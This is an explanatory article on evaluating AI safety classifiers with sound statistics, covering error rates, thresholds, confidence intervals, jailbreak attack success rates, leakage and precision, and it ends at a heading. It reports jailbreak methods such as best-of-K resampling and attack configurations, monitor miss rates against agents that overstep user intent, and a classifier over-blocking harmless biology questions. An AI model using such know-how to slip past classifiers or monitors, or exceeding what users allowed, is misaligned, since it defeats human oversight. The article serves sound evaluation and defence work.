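# How to evaluate AI safety classifiers with sound statistics: test design, thresholds and error bars

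## What a safety classifier does and how its errors are counted

A safety classifier is a program that reads text, or an action a computer is about to take, and scores how harmful it is. Companies run these classifiers alongside large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. When a score passes a set threshold, the classifier flags the item, and the surrounding software blocks it, reroutes it or sends it to a reviewer. Most safety classifiers are language models themselves, but they don't hold conversations. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, by Artificial Analysis, describes their only job as deciding whether content is safe and, if it is not, which policy it breaks. Safety classifiers are also commonly called "guardrail models" or "guard models".

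A classifier can fail by letting harmful content through or by flagging harmless content, and evaluating it means estimating how often it does each. Both errors mattered when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could have given real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and that refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The block also caught harmless questions; Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered the safeguard the day after the release.

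### Where the classifier sits

Some classifiers read the user's prompt, some read the model's reply, and some read both. Screening the prompt stops a bad request before the main model processes it. Screening the reply catches harmful answers to requests that looked innocent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic design that checks the reply as the model writes it. The classifier reads the reply together with the prompt because some harmful replies look harmless on their own.

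Their final system works in two stages. A classifier that reads the main model's internal activations, and needs very little computation, scores every exchange. In a month-long trial on live traffic, it passed about 5.5% of exchanges on to a larger classifier. For those exchanges, the system compared a weighted average of the two scores with a threshold, and it flagged 0.05% of all queries. Users are denied an answer only when the whole system flags an exchange, since a flag from the first classifier just triggers some extra computation.

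The consequences of a flag vary by product. When Fable 5's biology classifier flags a request, the software sends it to Opus 5, a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered, or a paused conversation if they have turned off automatic switching. The checks also cover files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a flag.

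Classifiers also check the actions of agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for the company's coding agent. Before the agent runs a command that could do damage, a classifier compares the command with what the user asked for. The classifier is given the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which could mislead it. If it blocks the command, the agent receives the reason and tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system escalates to a human. A false alarm usually leads to only one retry, so more false alarms are acceptable than if every flag ended the session. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default on several of its subscription plans.

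A classifier is rarely the only safeguard. OpenAI, for example, combines classifiers with models trained to refuse harmful requests and with later detection of misuse. The model may still refuse a prompt that the classifier misses, so the classifier's miss rate is not the failure rate of the whole system.

### Four outcomes and the rates they give

As an example, a hypothetical classifier gives every prompt a score between 0 and 1, where higher means more suspicious, and flags any prompt that scores above 0.7. About 0.1% of the prompts in its daily traffic are harmful. Its evaluators test it on 2,000 harmless prompts and 500 adversarial ones, meaning harmful requests reworked to get past a safeguard. They made the adversarial prompts from 50 attack templates, using ten requests per template.

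| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 460 (true positives) | 40 (false negatives) | 500 |
| Harmless | 20 (false positives) | 1,980 (true negatives) | 2,000 |

"Positive" here just means flagged. Three rates come straight off the rows:

- The detection rate is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags: 460 of 500, or 92%. Other names for it are recall, sensitivity and true-positive rate.
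- The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the rest of that row: 40 of 500, or 8%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags: 20 of 2,000, or 1%. Some authors report its complement, specificity, which is 99% here.

Each of these rates is calculated from a single row of the table, so it doesn't depend on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts in the test set. Precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, does depend on that mix because it is calculated from a column, which includes both kinds. Precision is 460 of 480 in this table, or 96%, but it would be far lower in traffic where only one prompt in a thousand is harmful.

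Published accounts sometimes present a flag rate as a false-positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues define their 0.05% as the share of all queries that the system refused. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a plain-language account of the same work, presents it as the refusal rate on harmless queries. If one query in a thousand were harmful, as in the invented traffic, a system could flag 0.05% of all queries without a single false positive. When harmful queries are rare, the flag rate is an approximate upper limit on the false-positive rate, but not an estimate of it.

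### Moving the threshold

The classifier's scores stay the same when its operators move the threshold. What changes is where they cut. Suppose the evaluators try two other cuts on the same 2,500 prompts:

| Threshold | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 of 500 (80%) | 2 of 2,000 (0.1%) |
| 0.7 | 460 of 500 (92%) | 20 of 2,000 (1%) |
| 0.5 | 480 of 500 (96%) | 100 of 2,000 (5%) |

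Each row is an operating point, the false-positive rate and detection rate at one threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 catches 20 more harmful prompts but also flags 80 more harmless ones. Changing the threshold can't improve both rates, because lowering it can only add flags and raising it can only remove them.

Real systems face the same trade-off, including some that don't give a numerical score. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 freely available classifiers on 79,331 prompts. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen Guard, answers "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", which amounts to a score with three values. It caught 47% of the unsafe prompts when "controversial" was counted as safe, and 84%, the highest detection rate of any model in the comparison, when "controversial" was counted as unsafe. The published precision figures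 imply that this change also raised the share of safe prompts flagged from about 7% to about 46%, an increase that a ranking by detection rate doesn't show.

Anthropic's auto mode uses a second check to reduce false positives, but this also increases misses. A fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, looks at each action, and a slower check with step-by-step reasoning reviews only the actions the filter flags. On 10,000 actions from employees' everyday work, adding the slower check cut the false-positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. (6.6% of 52 is not a whole number of cases, so that figure may be an average over several runs.) False positives fell and misses rose because the second check sees only flagged actions, so it can remove flags but not add them.

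The right balance between misses and false alarms depends on which error does more harm. Artificial Analysis suggests that a social platform may tolerate some misses to avoid blocking ordinary posts, while a clinical tool or a child-safety system should accept more false alarms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for the company's deliberate choice to have its classifiers block requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through.

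The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the detection rate on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis for every threshold. When the threshold is above every score, the classifier flags nothing and the curve is at the bottom left corner. As the threshold falls, each harmful prompt it passes moves the curve up by 1/500, and each harmless prompt moves it right by 1/2,000. Once the threshold is below every score, the classifier flags everything and the curve has reached the top right corner. The invented classifier's curve rises to 80% detection while the false-positive rate is still close to zero, passes 92% at a false-positive rate of 1%, and then flattens. Random scores would give a diagonal line, and a perfect classifier's curve would run straight up the left edge and then along the top.

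A better classifier has a higher curve. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier, retrained it, and reported about 85% fewer biology-related switches to the weaker model. The company says the new version is better at telling harmless questions from risky ones, which would mean a higher curve. But a looser threshold would also have reduced the switches, by moving the old classifier along its existing curve. The change in the miss rate would help to show which happened, but in its announcement Anthropic says only that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use content.

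The usual one-number summary of the curve is the area under it, the AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{harmful}} > S_{\text{harmless}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(S_{\text{harmful}} = S_{\text{harmless}})$$

AUROC, the area under the curve, equals the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. When the threshold is set at one harmless prompt's score, the height of the curve is the share of harmful prompts that score above that prompt. Averaging this height over all the harmless prompts gives both the area and the fraction of harmful–harmless pairs that the classifier ranks correctly. The invented test set contains 500 × 2,000, or one million, such pairs. Joining its three operating points and the two corners with straight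 lines gives an AUROC of about 0.98. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it measures how well the scores rank prompts but not which mistakes a deployed product will make.

### Why a measured rate is an estimate

The 8% miss rate describes 500 particular prompts, but the evaluators want the rate in a larger population, such as all the prompts that attackers of this kind might send. Statisticians call that population rate the estimand, or target quantity. Another 500 prompts from the same population might have produced 33 or 49 misses instead of 40.

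The standard error measures the typical size of such swings. It is the standard deviation of the estimate over many repeated samples of the same size. If the 500 prompts were independent draws, the standard error of the miss rate would be about 1.2 percentage points.

A confidence interval expresses the same uncertainty as a range. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose ranges contain the true value 95% of the time over repeated sampling. The 95% applies to the procedure, since any single interval either contains the true rate or does not. For 40 misses among 500 independent prompts, a standard procedure gives an interval of roughly 6% to 11%. The invented classifier needs a wider interval because its test prompts are not independent. Ten prompts from one attack template tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than ten unrelated ones.

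All of this concerns random error, which arises from chance in which items are sampled. Bias is the difference between the estimate's average over repeated samples and the target quantity. Collecting more items of the same kind reduces random error but not bias. A confidence interval normally reflects only random error, so a large, badly chosen test set produces a narrow interval around the wrong value.

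In Anthropic's test of auto mode on real cases, the 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much larger test, in which researchers planted one clearly dangerous command in each of 1,053 people's coding sessions. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands and missed 11%, and if the commands are independent, the 95% interval is only about 9% to 13%.

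The 11% figure is more precise than the one from the 52 real cases, but it is quite possibly a biased estimate of how often auto mode misses real oversteps. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to the action. That question probably comes up much less often with planted, clearly dangerous commands. The 52 real cases are also biased, because Anthropic collected them from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so harmful actions that nobody noticed are missing.

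A single error rate can contain biases in opposite directions. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against some of them, and Apollo then tested it again, adding attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% figure is too low as a forecast for new attacks, because Anthropic had already worked on some of the attacks in the test. It is probably too high for ordinary use, because Apollo built the attacks to find weak points, and Anthropic warns against reading it as the miss rate on real traffic. Collecting ten times as many attacks in the same way would not correct either bias.

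## Defining the rate to be measured and building a test set to match

The hypothetical classifier missed 40 of 500 adversarial prompts. That 8% could refer to at least four miss rates: the rate on these exact prompts, on new requests put into the same 50 templates, on new templates, or on whatever attackers send next month. The test measures the first rate directly, but the other three are estimates. Each of those needs a different test set, so the evaluators have to choose which rate to measure before they collect prompts.

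NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy in AI 800-3, a 2026 publication on evaluating AI. According to Executive Gov's summary, "benchmark accuracy" is performance on a fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across a wider population of similar questions. Safety evaluations nearly always need generalized accuracy, so evaluators have to specify the population.

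### What an attack success rate estimates

Most work on this problem concerns attacks on chatbots. Researchers report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge (a person or a model) counts as successful. The same arguments apply to a classifier's miss rate on adversarial prompts, because each miss is a success for the attacker.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a population quantity. Their framework defines that quantity through four choices:

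- The success criterion says exactly what counts as a harmful result, as a perfect judge would apply it.
- The goal distribution is the population of harmful requests that the test prompts represent.
- The conditions cover what attackers know, what they can access and what resources they have.
- The aggregation rule turns the outcomes of several attempts at one request into a single verdict.

For the invented classifier, a full definition might be the probability that a request from the operator's list of prohibited topics, put into one of the 50 templates and sent once by someone who can't see the score, scores 0.7 or less. Allowing the request to be sent up to ten times would define a different quantity for the same classifier.

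Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two target quantities are worth comparing. A drug trial that compared two-year survival on the new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail this condition, however many patients it enrolled. The second, measurement validity, is that each measured rate is a sound estimate of its target. It fails when the test prompts don't represent the goals or when the judge's verdicts depart from the success criterion. Confidence intervals don't correct for either failure.

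Chouldechova and colleagues found a published equivalent of the survival example. An earlier study had reported that one attack succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. The first attack drew 392 replies per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. The second drew only one reply per request. If a request has a 1% chance of success per reply, 392 independent replies give a 98% chance of at least one success.

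### One attempt or many

That 98% comes from a short calculation. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *K* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*, and

$$P(\text{at least one success in } K) = 1-(1-p)^K$$

The result of each attempt here has to depend partly on chance. Many classifiers always give identical text the same score, so the variation has to come from the attacker rewording the prompt or the main model writing a different reply for the classifier to check.

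With *p* at 8%, ten attempts give the attacker a 57% chance. That figure assumes that every request has the same 8% chance, which is almost never true. Some requests may get through often and others never. The average over requests can stay at 8% while the result of repeated attempts varies enormously:

| Attempts per request | Every request has an 8% chance | Chances vary, averaging 8% | 8% of requests always get through, the rest never |
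|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 10 | 57% | 31% | 8% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 55% | 8% |

The outer columns show the limits. Extra attempts raise the miss rate most when every request is slightly vulnerable, and not at all when each request either always or never gets through. A one-attempt miss rate of 8% could therefore become anything from 8% to 57% at ten attempts, and only a test with repeated attempts can narrow that range.

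The middle column uses a model from Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They let the success probability vary between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Averaging the formula above over that distribution gives

$$P(\text{at least one success in } K) = 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+K)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+K)} \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,K^{-\alpha}$$

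where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. (The table uses α = 0.2 and β = 2.3, whose mean is 8%.) When all requests are equally vulnerable, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with *K*. Here it shrinks only as a power of *K*, and slowly if α is small, which happens when many requests have a success probability close to zero.

The ranking of two attacks can therefore change as the number of attempts grows. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that one attack had a lower success rate than another at a single attempt but a higher one by 15 attempts. They also used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000, with an average error of under two percentage points, compared with 12 for a naive baseline. The prediction relies on the shape of the distribution near zero, where data are scarcest, because 100 attempts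 will rarely distinguish a request that gets through once in 10,000 tries from one that never does.

Chouldechova and colleagues showed the same effect in a single model. They gave 100 harmful prompts to Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, and sampled 49 replies per prompt under each of 49 settings for how the model picks words. The one-attempt success rate stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the wording is). The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed on any one try, but more of them went from practically no chance of success to a slight one. This moved the model from the right-hand column of the table towards the left.

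Chouldechova and colleagues then asked how much of a sophisticated attack's success comes from the number of tries. Another group had tested 17 attack methods on 160 requests, and the best had an 88% success rate against Llama 2 7B Chat with about 50 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same model the 160 requests unaltered, 50 times each at temperature 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The original study had reported a 31% success rate for a single unaltered try.

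The 83% may be too high. The two studies used different judges, very high temperatures can produce garbled text, and every extra reply gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent Llama 2 7B 50 unaltered requests 100 times each, at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. A check for refusal phrases found at least one success for all 50 requests. A language model judging the content of the replies found one for 25, and one of the researchers, reading informally, found one for about 21. Even the lowest count is far above the single-try result, which was zero under both the phrase check and the model judge. Both groups recommend that any attack allowed many tries be compared with plain repetition on the same budget.

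For a classifier, the right *K* depends on the product. Suppose the operator of the invented classifier suspends an account after three flags. If each attempt has an 8% chance of getting through, an attacker with one account has a 22% chance of getting something through before the suspension. An attacker who can open new accounts freely can keep trying. A curve of miss rate against number of attempts covers both cases, and evaluators can draw it from the same data if they log each attempt separately.

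*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if all *K* attempts succeed. This rule suits a test of how reliably an attack works, and the measured rate falls as *K* grows.

### Configurations and judges

Most attacks have adjustable settings, and published results often cover only one or a few configurations. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran one attack family in 36 configurations on 100 harmful prompts against Mistral-7B, a small open model. The best configuration succeeded on 81% of the prompts and the average one on 16%, but at least one configuration succeeded on every prompt. For a second family, run in nine configurations, the best succeeded on 69% of prompts and the average one on 40%, while at least one succeeded on 88%.

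Maple and colleagues want papers to report the best, the mean and the union, along with the list of configurations. This is better than reporting a single figure, but each number needs careful interpretation. The mean depends on which configurations the researchers chose to include. Over half of the 36 scored 2% or less, and adding more weak ones would have lowered the mean further. Maple and colleagues attribute the union to different configurations succeeding on different prompts, but it also reflects having 36 attempts at each prompt. Running the best configuration 36 times might well have passed 81% too, and a control with repeated runs would separate the two effects.

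Evaluators who pick the most successful attack template and measure it on the same prompts tend to overstate its miss rate. Suppose all 50 of the invented classifier's attack templates had the same true miss rate of 8%, with independent prompts. There is about an 87% chance that at least one template would show three or more misses in its ten requests. An evaluator who reported the most successful template would therefore probably give a miss rate of 30% or higher, by luck alone. Chouldechova and colleagues list "best in-sample" and "best on new prompts" as separate target quantities for this reason. To estimate the second, evaluators can pick the most successful template on one batch of requests and measure it on a fresh batch.

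Nguyen and colleagues show how much such choices can change a published ranking. They tested eight attacks on 50 requests. Against Vicuna-7B, another open model, one attack succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 replies per request, and a second succeeded on 32% with a single reply. When a new protocol allowed both at most five replies, the first fell to 16% and the second rose to 66%. The new protocol also cut the first attack's starting points from five to one, so the number of replies doesn't explain the whole reversal.

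The judge had an even larger effect. Over three models, one attack family scored 96.0% when success meant the absence of refusal phrases and 2.7% when a language model judged the content. It ranked first of eight under the first judge and last under the second. In 31 of 50 Vicuna replies that the researchers read, the model had only restated the request. Here the two judges are applying different success criteria, and a report that leaves out the criterion leaves the reader to guess which rate it contains. (Judges also make mistakes under a fixed criterion, which is a matter for correction later.)

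### Messages, tasks and false alarms

A classifier that checks every step of an agent's task has many chances to raise a false alarm on a harmless user, who may care only whether the task was interrupted. Evaluators therefore have to choose a unit of analysis, which is the thing they count once. It could be a message, a conversation, a task or a user.

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) calculates how the false-positive rate changes when it is measured per task instead of per item. Suppose a classifier scores *n* items in a harmless task and has a false-positive rate of *p* on each item. If the alarms are independent, the task raises none with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the false-positive rate per task is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A 5% rate per item becomes 22.6% per task with five items, 40.1% with ten and 64.2% with twenty.

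Alarms within a task are rarely independent. Without that assumption, only bounds remain:

$$p \;\le\; P(\text{at least one false alarm in the task}) \;\le\; \min(1,\, np)$$

The lower bound holds because an alarm on the first item, which has probability *p*, is enough to give the task at least one alarm. The task rate equals this bound if the items always trigger together or not at all. The upper bound is the sum of the *n* separate probabilities, which counts overlapping alarms more than once, so the task rate equals it only if no two alarms ever occur in the same task. For ten items at 5%, the task rate can be anywhere from 5% to 50%. Testing more single items doesn't narrow this range, because it doesn't show how often alarms occur together within a task.

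The invented classifier flags 1% of harmless prompts. In a conversation of 20 harmless prompts, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18% if the alarms are independent, and can be anywhere from 1% to 20% if they aren't. For real conversations the chance is probably well below 18%, because false alarms cluster. A student who asks 20 questions about toxicology is far more likely to trigger them than someone planning a holiday. The same few people then get most of the alarms, which you can see in a breakdown by user but not in the message rate or the conversation rate.

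Evaluators can measure the task rate directly, without a formula, by sampling whole harmless tasks, taking the highest score in each, and calculating the share of tasks in which that score exceeds the threshold. The sample should match how people use the product. One of Gao's tests treated ten attempts at the same task as one unit, which suits a system that retries. Gao calls it a stress test and warns against reading its result as the rate for a single run.

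The unit for measuring an error rate should match the consequence of the error. When Anthropic's auto mode wrongly blocks a command, the agent usually just retries, so the command is a sensible unit for measuring those errors. But three blocks in a row bring in a human, and how often that happens has to be measured over whole sessions.

Repetition can also raise the detection rate. If the classifier has an independent 30% chance of catching each of ten steps in a harmful task, it catches the task 97% of the time. If the steps are so similar that it catches either all of them or none, it catches the task only 30% of the time. An alarm after the harmful step may come too late, so a task-level detection rate needs a rule for which alarms count.

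### Sampling harmful and harmless prompts separately

A random sample of 2,500 prompts from the invented classifier's traffic would contain two or three harmful ones. Evaluators would have to label about half a million prompts to find 500 harmful ones this way. Sampling harmful and harmless prompts separately is better. The artificial mix distorts precision, but not the miss rate or the false-positive rate.

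Harmful prompts from real traffic are valuable test cases, but operators need to find them without relying on the classifier, for example through random audits or investigations of suspicious accounts. If they collect only prompts the classifier flagged, the measured miss rate will be zero because the test set excludes every prompt it missed.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a classifier that its operators keep updating as new threats appear. For each new threat, they build a test set from production traffic after setting aside the 30 or more examples that seeded the update. They also test on independently reproduced attacks to check that the improvement isn't limited to their own traffic.

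The harmful prompts also have to be harmful under the success criterion. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 requests from the study of 17 attacks, each of which was supposed to break a provider's usage policy. One was a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They also judged ten prompts under "political activities" and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one, was borderline for seven and was clearly fine for two. A sensible classifier would let those two through, but a test that labels them harmful would count both as misses.

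The harmless prompts should come in at least two groups. Ordinary traffic shows how often the classifier wrongly flags typical users. Harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a nurse's question about overdoses, show whether it can distinguish a sensitive topic from harmful intent. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GUARDSET-X*, built a large set of the second kind. They generated harmful examples from written safety rules, then had a model turn those examples into harmless counterparts on the same topics. They keep adversarially altered items as a separate scenario.

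Pooling ordinary traffic with lookalikes produces a false-positive rate that is accurate for neither group. Suppose the 2,000 harmless prompts in the invented test are ordinary traffic, with 20 flags, and the evaluators add 400 lookalikes, of which the classifier flags 40. The separate rates are 1% and 10%, and the pooled rate is 2.5%. Adding another 400 lookalikes with the same flag rate would raise the pooled rate to 3.6%, even though the classifier had not changed.

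Differences of this size occur even among sources not designed to be difficult. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained a classifier on a language model's internal activations and tested it on five harmless datasets that were not in its training data. At one fixed threshold, the classifier flagged 0.4% of a set of general questions and instructions and 17.4% of a set of company emails. An operator whose users paste in a lot of email would learn little from the average of these two rates.

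Evaluators should record each item's template, source, author and underlying request. These fields show which items belong to the same cluster, which is needed to calculate the error bars. They also let someone recompute the results later under a different rule. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because the logs from earlier work weren't detailed enough to reanalyse.

### Duplicates and leakage

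Leakage occurs when test items, or items closely related to them, have influenced the classifier's training or threshold. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of research on language models and security, found leakage in 57% of the papers it covered. In its own experiment with models that detect flaws in program code, adding between 20% and 100% of the test set to the training data raised scores almost linearly with the share added.

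Prompts from the same template are harder to deal with than exact copies, because they can share little wording and still be similar enough for a classifier trained on one to recognise the other. A random split by row puts these related prompts on both sides. If the invented classifier's developers split their 500 adversarial prompts in half at random, nearly all 50 templates would appear in both halves.

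Fomin measured how much this matters, using 18 public datasets with 105,000 prompts. When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the classifier's AUROC was 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset entirely and trained on the rest, it was 0.912. On one collection made up only of attacks, the detection rate fell from 99.5% to 79.4%, so the miss rate went from 0.5% to about 21%. (The two figures come from different samples of that collection, but sampling noise can't explain a gap that large.)

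The likely reason is that the classifier had partly learned to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. Eleven of the datasets contained either only harmful prompts or only harmless ones, so recognising the dataset was enough to label those prompts correctly. Fomin trained a second classifier to identify a prompt's dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the whole gap, since removing the ones identified barely changed the results.

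To fix this, evaluators should assign each whole cluster to either the development set or the test set. For the invented classifier, that could mean 25 templates for development and 25 for testing. If the templates share underlying requests, each request should also appear in only one set, because a classifier can memorise a request as easily as a template. Gao found that 207 of the 969 test requests in one published dataset also appeared in its training set, and so reported separate results for the other 762.

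Holding out only attack sources protects the miss rate, but the false-positive rate would still look better than it should if the harmless test prompts came from sources used in training. Narendra (2026), in *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)*, holds out one source of attacks and one source of harmless prompts at the same time, and repeats this for every pair. With six attack sources and four harmless ones, that makes 24 rounds of training and testing.

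Narendra also checks that the sources differ. A source qualifies only if at most 5% of its prompts share a run of 13 words with any other source of the same class, and at most 5% closely paraphrase a prompt from any other such source. The paraphrase check compares numerical representations of meaning and counts a similarity of 0.85 or more as a match. All 14 candidate sources passed. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes a classifier for AI agents, uses test prompts written from templates and scenarios not used in training, and excludes any test item that nearly duplicates a training item.

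Duplicates within the test set need different handling in adversarial sets and in samples of ordinary traffic. In an adversarial set, 30 near-copies of one prompt make that prompt count 30 times, so removing the extras is usually right. Nguyen and colleagues used a set of 50 requests that earlier researchers had taken from a larger benchmark, leaving out near-duplicates. In a sample of ordinary traffic, repeats show how often people make a request, so evaluators should keep them and record each group of repeats as one cluster. If a thousand people a day ask the same harmless question and the classifier flags it, that is a thousand false alarms, and deleting the copies would leave 999 of them uncounted.

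Splitting by row gives a fair estimate of performance on new requests in templates the developers have already seen, which is reasonable to measure for attacks already in circulation. It becomes leakage when the evaluators present the result as the rate for new templates.

### What an adversarial test set can support

Even with a clean split, the 50 templates are just the attacks that certain people happened to find or invent with the skills and time they had. They aren't a random sample of future attacks, because there is no list of all future attacks to draw from. Attackers also respond to the classifier by dropping attacks that fail and sharing those that work.

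The effect of that selection is easy to write down. If template *t* has miss rate *m<sub>t</sub>* and makes up a share *w<sub>t</sub>* of the attacks, the overall miss rate is

$$\text{miss rate} = \sum_t w_t\, m_t$$

The invented test gives every template the same share, 1/50. Suppose the classifier always misses four templates, which account for all 40 misses, and always catches the other 46. Its miss rate on the test is 8%. If attackers notice and send half of their prompts through those four templates, the miss rate rises to 50%, even though the classifier and the templates haven't changed. If attackers use only those four, it rises to 100%.

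Holding out whole sources doesn't remove this difficulty. Fomin points out that it tests a classifier on unfamiliar but fixed data, and that a classifier could do well on this test and still fail against an attack designed to beat it. The held-out datasets may also be easier or harder than real traffic, and the gap doesn't show which.

The 8% does support a claim about the process that produced the prompts. If a red team with a stated brief and a fixed number of days wrote the templates, and the evaluators tested all of them, the result estimates how another such team's templates would fare. That estimate would no longer hold if the evaluators dropped templates that seemed weak. The same test can show whether an update reduced misses on these attacks, as long as the developers didn't train on them.

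Even one reproducible miss on a harmful request proves, without any sampling theory, that the classifier has a weakness, whatever its average miss rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of red-teaming from their criticism because its purpose is to find examples, so it doesn't have to produce a rate. If one template gets all ten of its requests past the invented classifier, that weakness is worth fixing before anyone measures how common the template is.

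## Choosing measures and an operating point when harmful cases are rare

One in five prompts in the invented test set is harmful, compared with one in a thousand in the traffic, so the classifier's precision on the test set doesn't apply to the traffic. If the harmful prompts are similar in both, and so are the harmless ones, evaluators can calculate precision on the traffic from the detection rate, the false-positive rate and the prevalence (the share of traffic prompts that are harmful).

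### From error rates to precision

Let π be the prevalence, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-positive rate. Harmful flagged prompts make up π*D* of all traffic, and harmless flagged prompts make up (1 − π)*F*. Precision is the harmful part divided by the total:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

At a threshold of 0.7, the invented classifier has a detection rate of 92% and a false-positive rate of 1%. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, its precision would be 98.9%. In its traffic, where the prevalence is 0.1%, its precision is 8.4%. Out of a million prompts, it correctly flags 920 of the 1,000 harmful ones and wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones.

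The same formula is easier to use as odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{D}{F}$$

A flag multiplies the odds that a prompt is harmful by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, *D*/*F*, which is 92 here. The odds start at 1 to 999, so a flag raises them to 92 to 999, which is a precision of 8.4%. Catching every harmful prompt would raise precision only to 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.05%, with detection still at 92%, would raise it to 64.8%.

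Precision is also very sensitive to the prevalence of harmful prompts, which operators rarely know well. With the same two error rates, precision would be 48% if 1% of prompts were harmful and 0.9% if 0.01% were. Operators can estimate prevalence by labelling a sample of traffic.

Accuracy, the share of all prompts that the classifier gets right, is close to useless here. The invented classifier would be 99.0% accurate on its traffic, while a program that never flagged anything would reach 99.9%.

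### F1 and averages over benchmarks

The most common single score for safety classifiers is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times D}{\text{precision} + D}$$

F1 is calculated partly from precision, so it also falls as prevalence falls. The invented classifier's F1 is about 0.95 on a balanced test set and 0.15 at a prevalence of 0.1%.

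An average F1 over several benchmarks is hard to interpret because F1 depends on the share of harmful cases in each one. Artificial Analysis ranks classifiers by their average F1 on three datasets, weighted equally. About 7% of the prompts in one of them, ToxicChat, are toxic, while 44% (200 of 450) in another, XSTest, are unsafe. A classifier that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 0.13 on ToxicChat and 0.62 on XSTest.

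Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones on both datasets. Its F1 would be 0.56 on ToxicChat and 0.89 on XSTest. The scores differ only because the datasets contain different proportions of harmful prompts. Halving its false-positive rate would raise F1 by 0.14 on ToxicChat and 0.03 on XSTest, while halving its miss rate would raise F1 by between 0.02 and 0.03 on each. The average therefore gives false alarms on ToxicChat far more weight than any other error, which is an unintended effect of using F1. Artificial Analysis also publishes detection rate and specificity separately, and neither depends on the proportion of harmful prompts.

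A leaderboard from HiveTrace avoids dependence on prevalence by replacing precision with specificity, the share of harmless content that a classifier lets through. Its score for each dataset is the harmonic mean of specificity and detection rate, which for the invented classifier is 0.95 at any prevalence. But this score treats a percentage point of false-positive rate as equal to a point of miss rate, even though in a million prompts from the invented traffic the first is 9,990 false alarms and the second is ten missed prompts. Reporting the two rates separately for each benchmark is more useful, because readers can combine them with their own prevalence.

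### ROC curves, precision-recall curves and fixed false-positive rates

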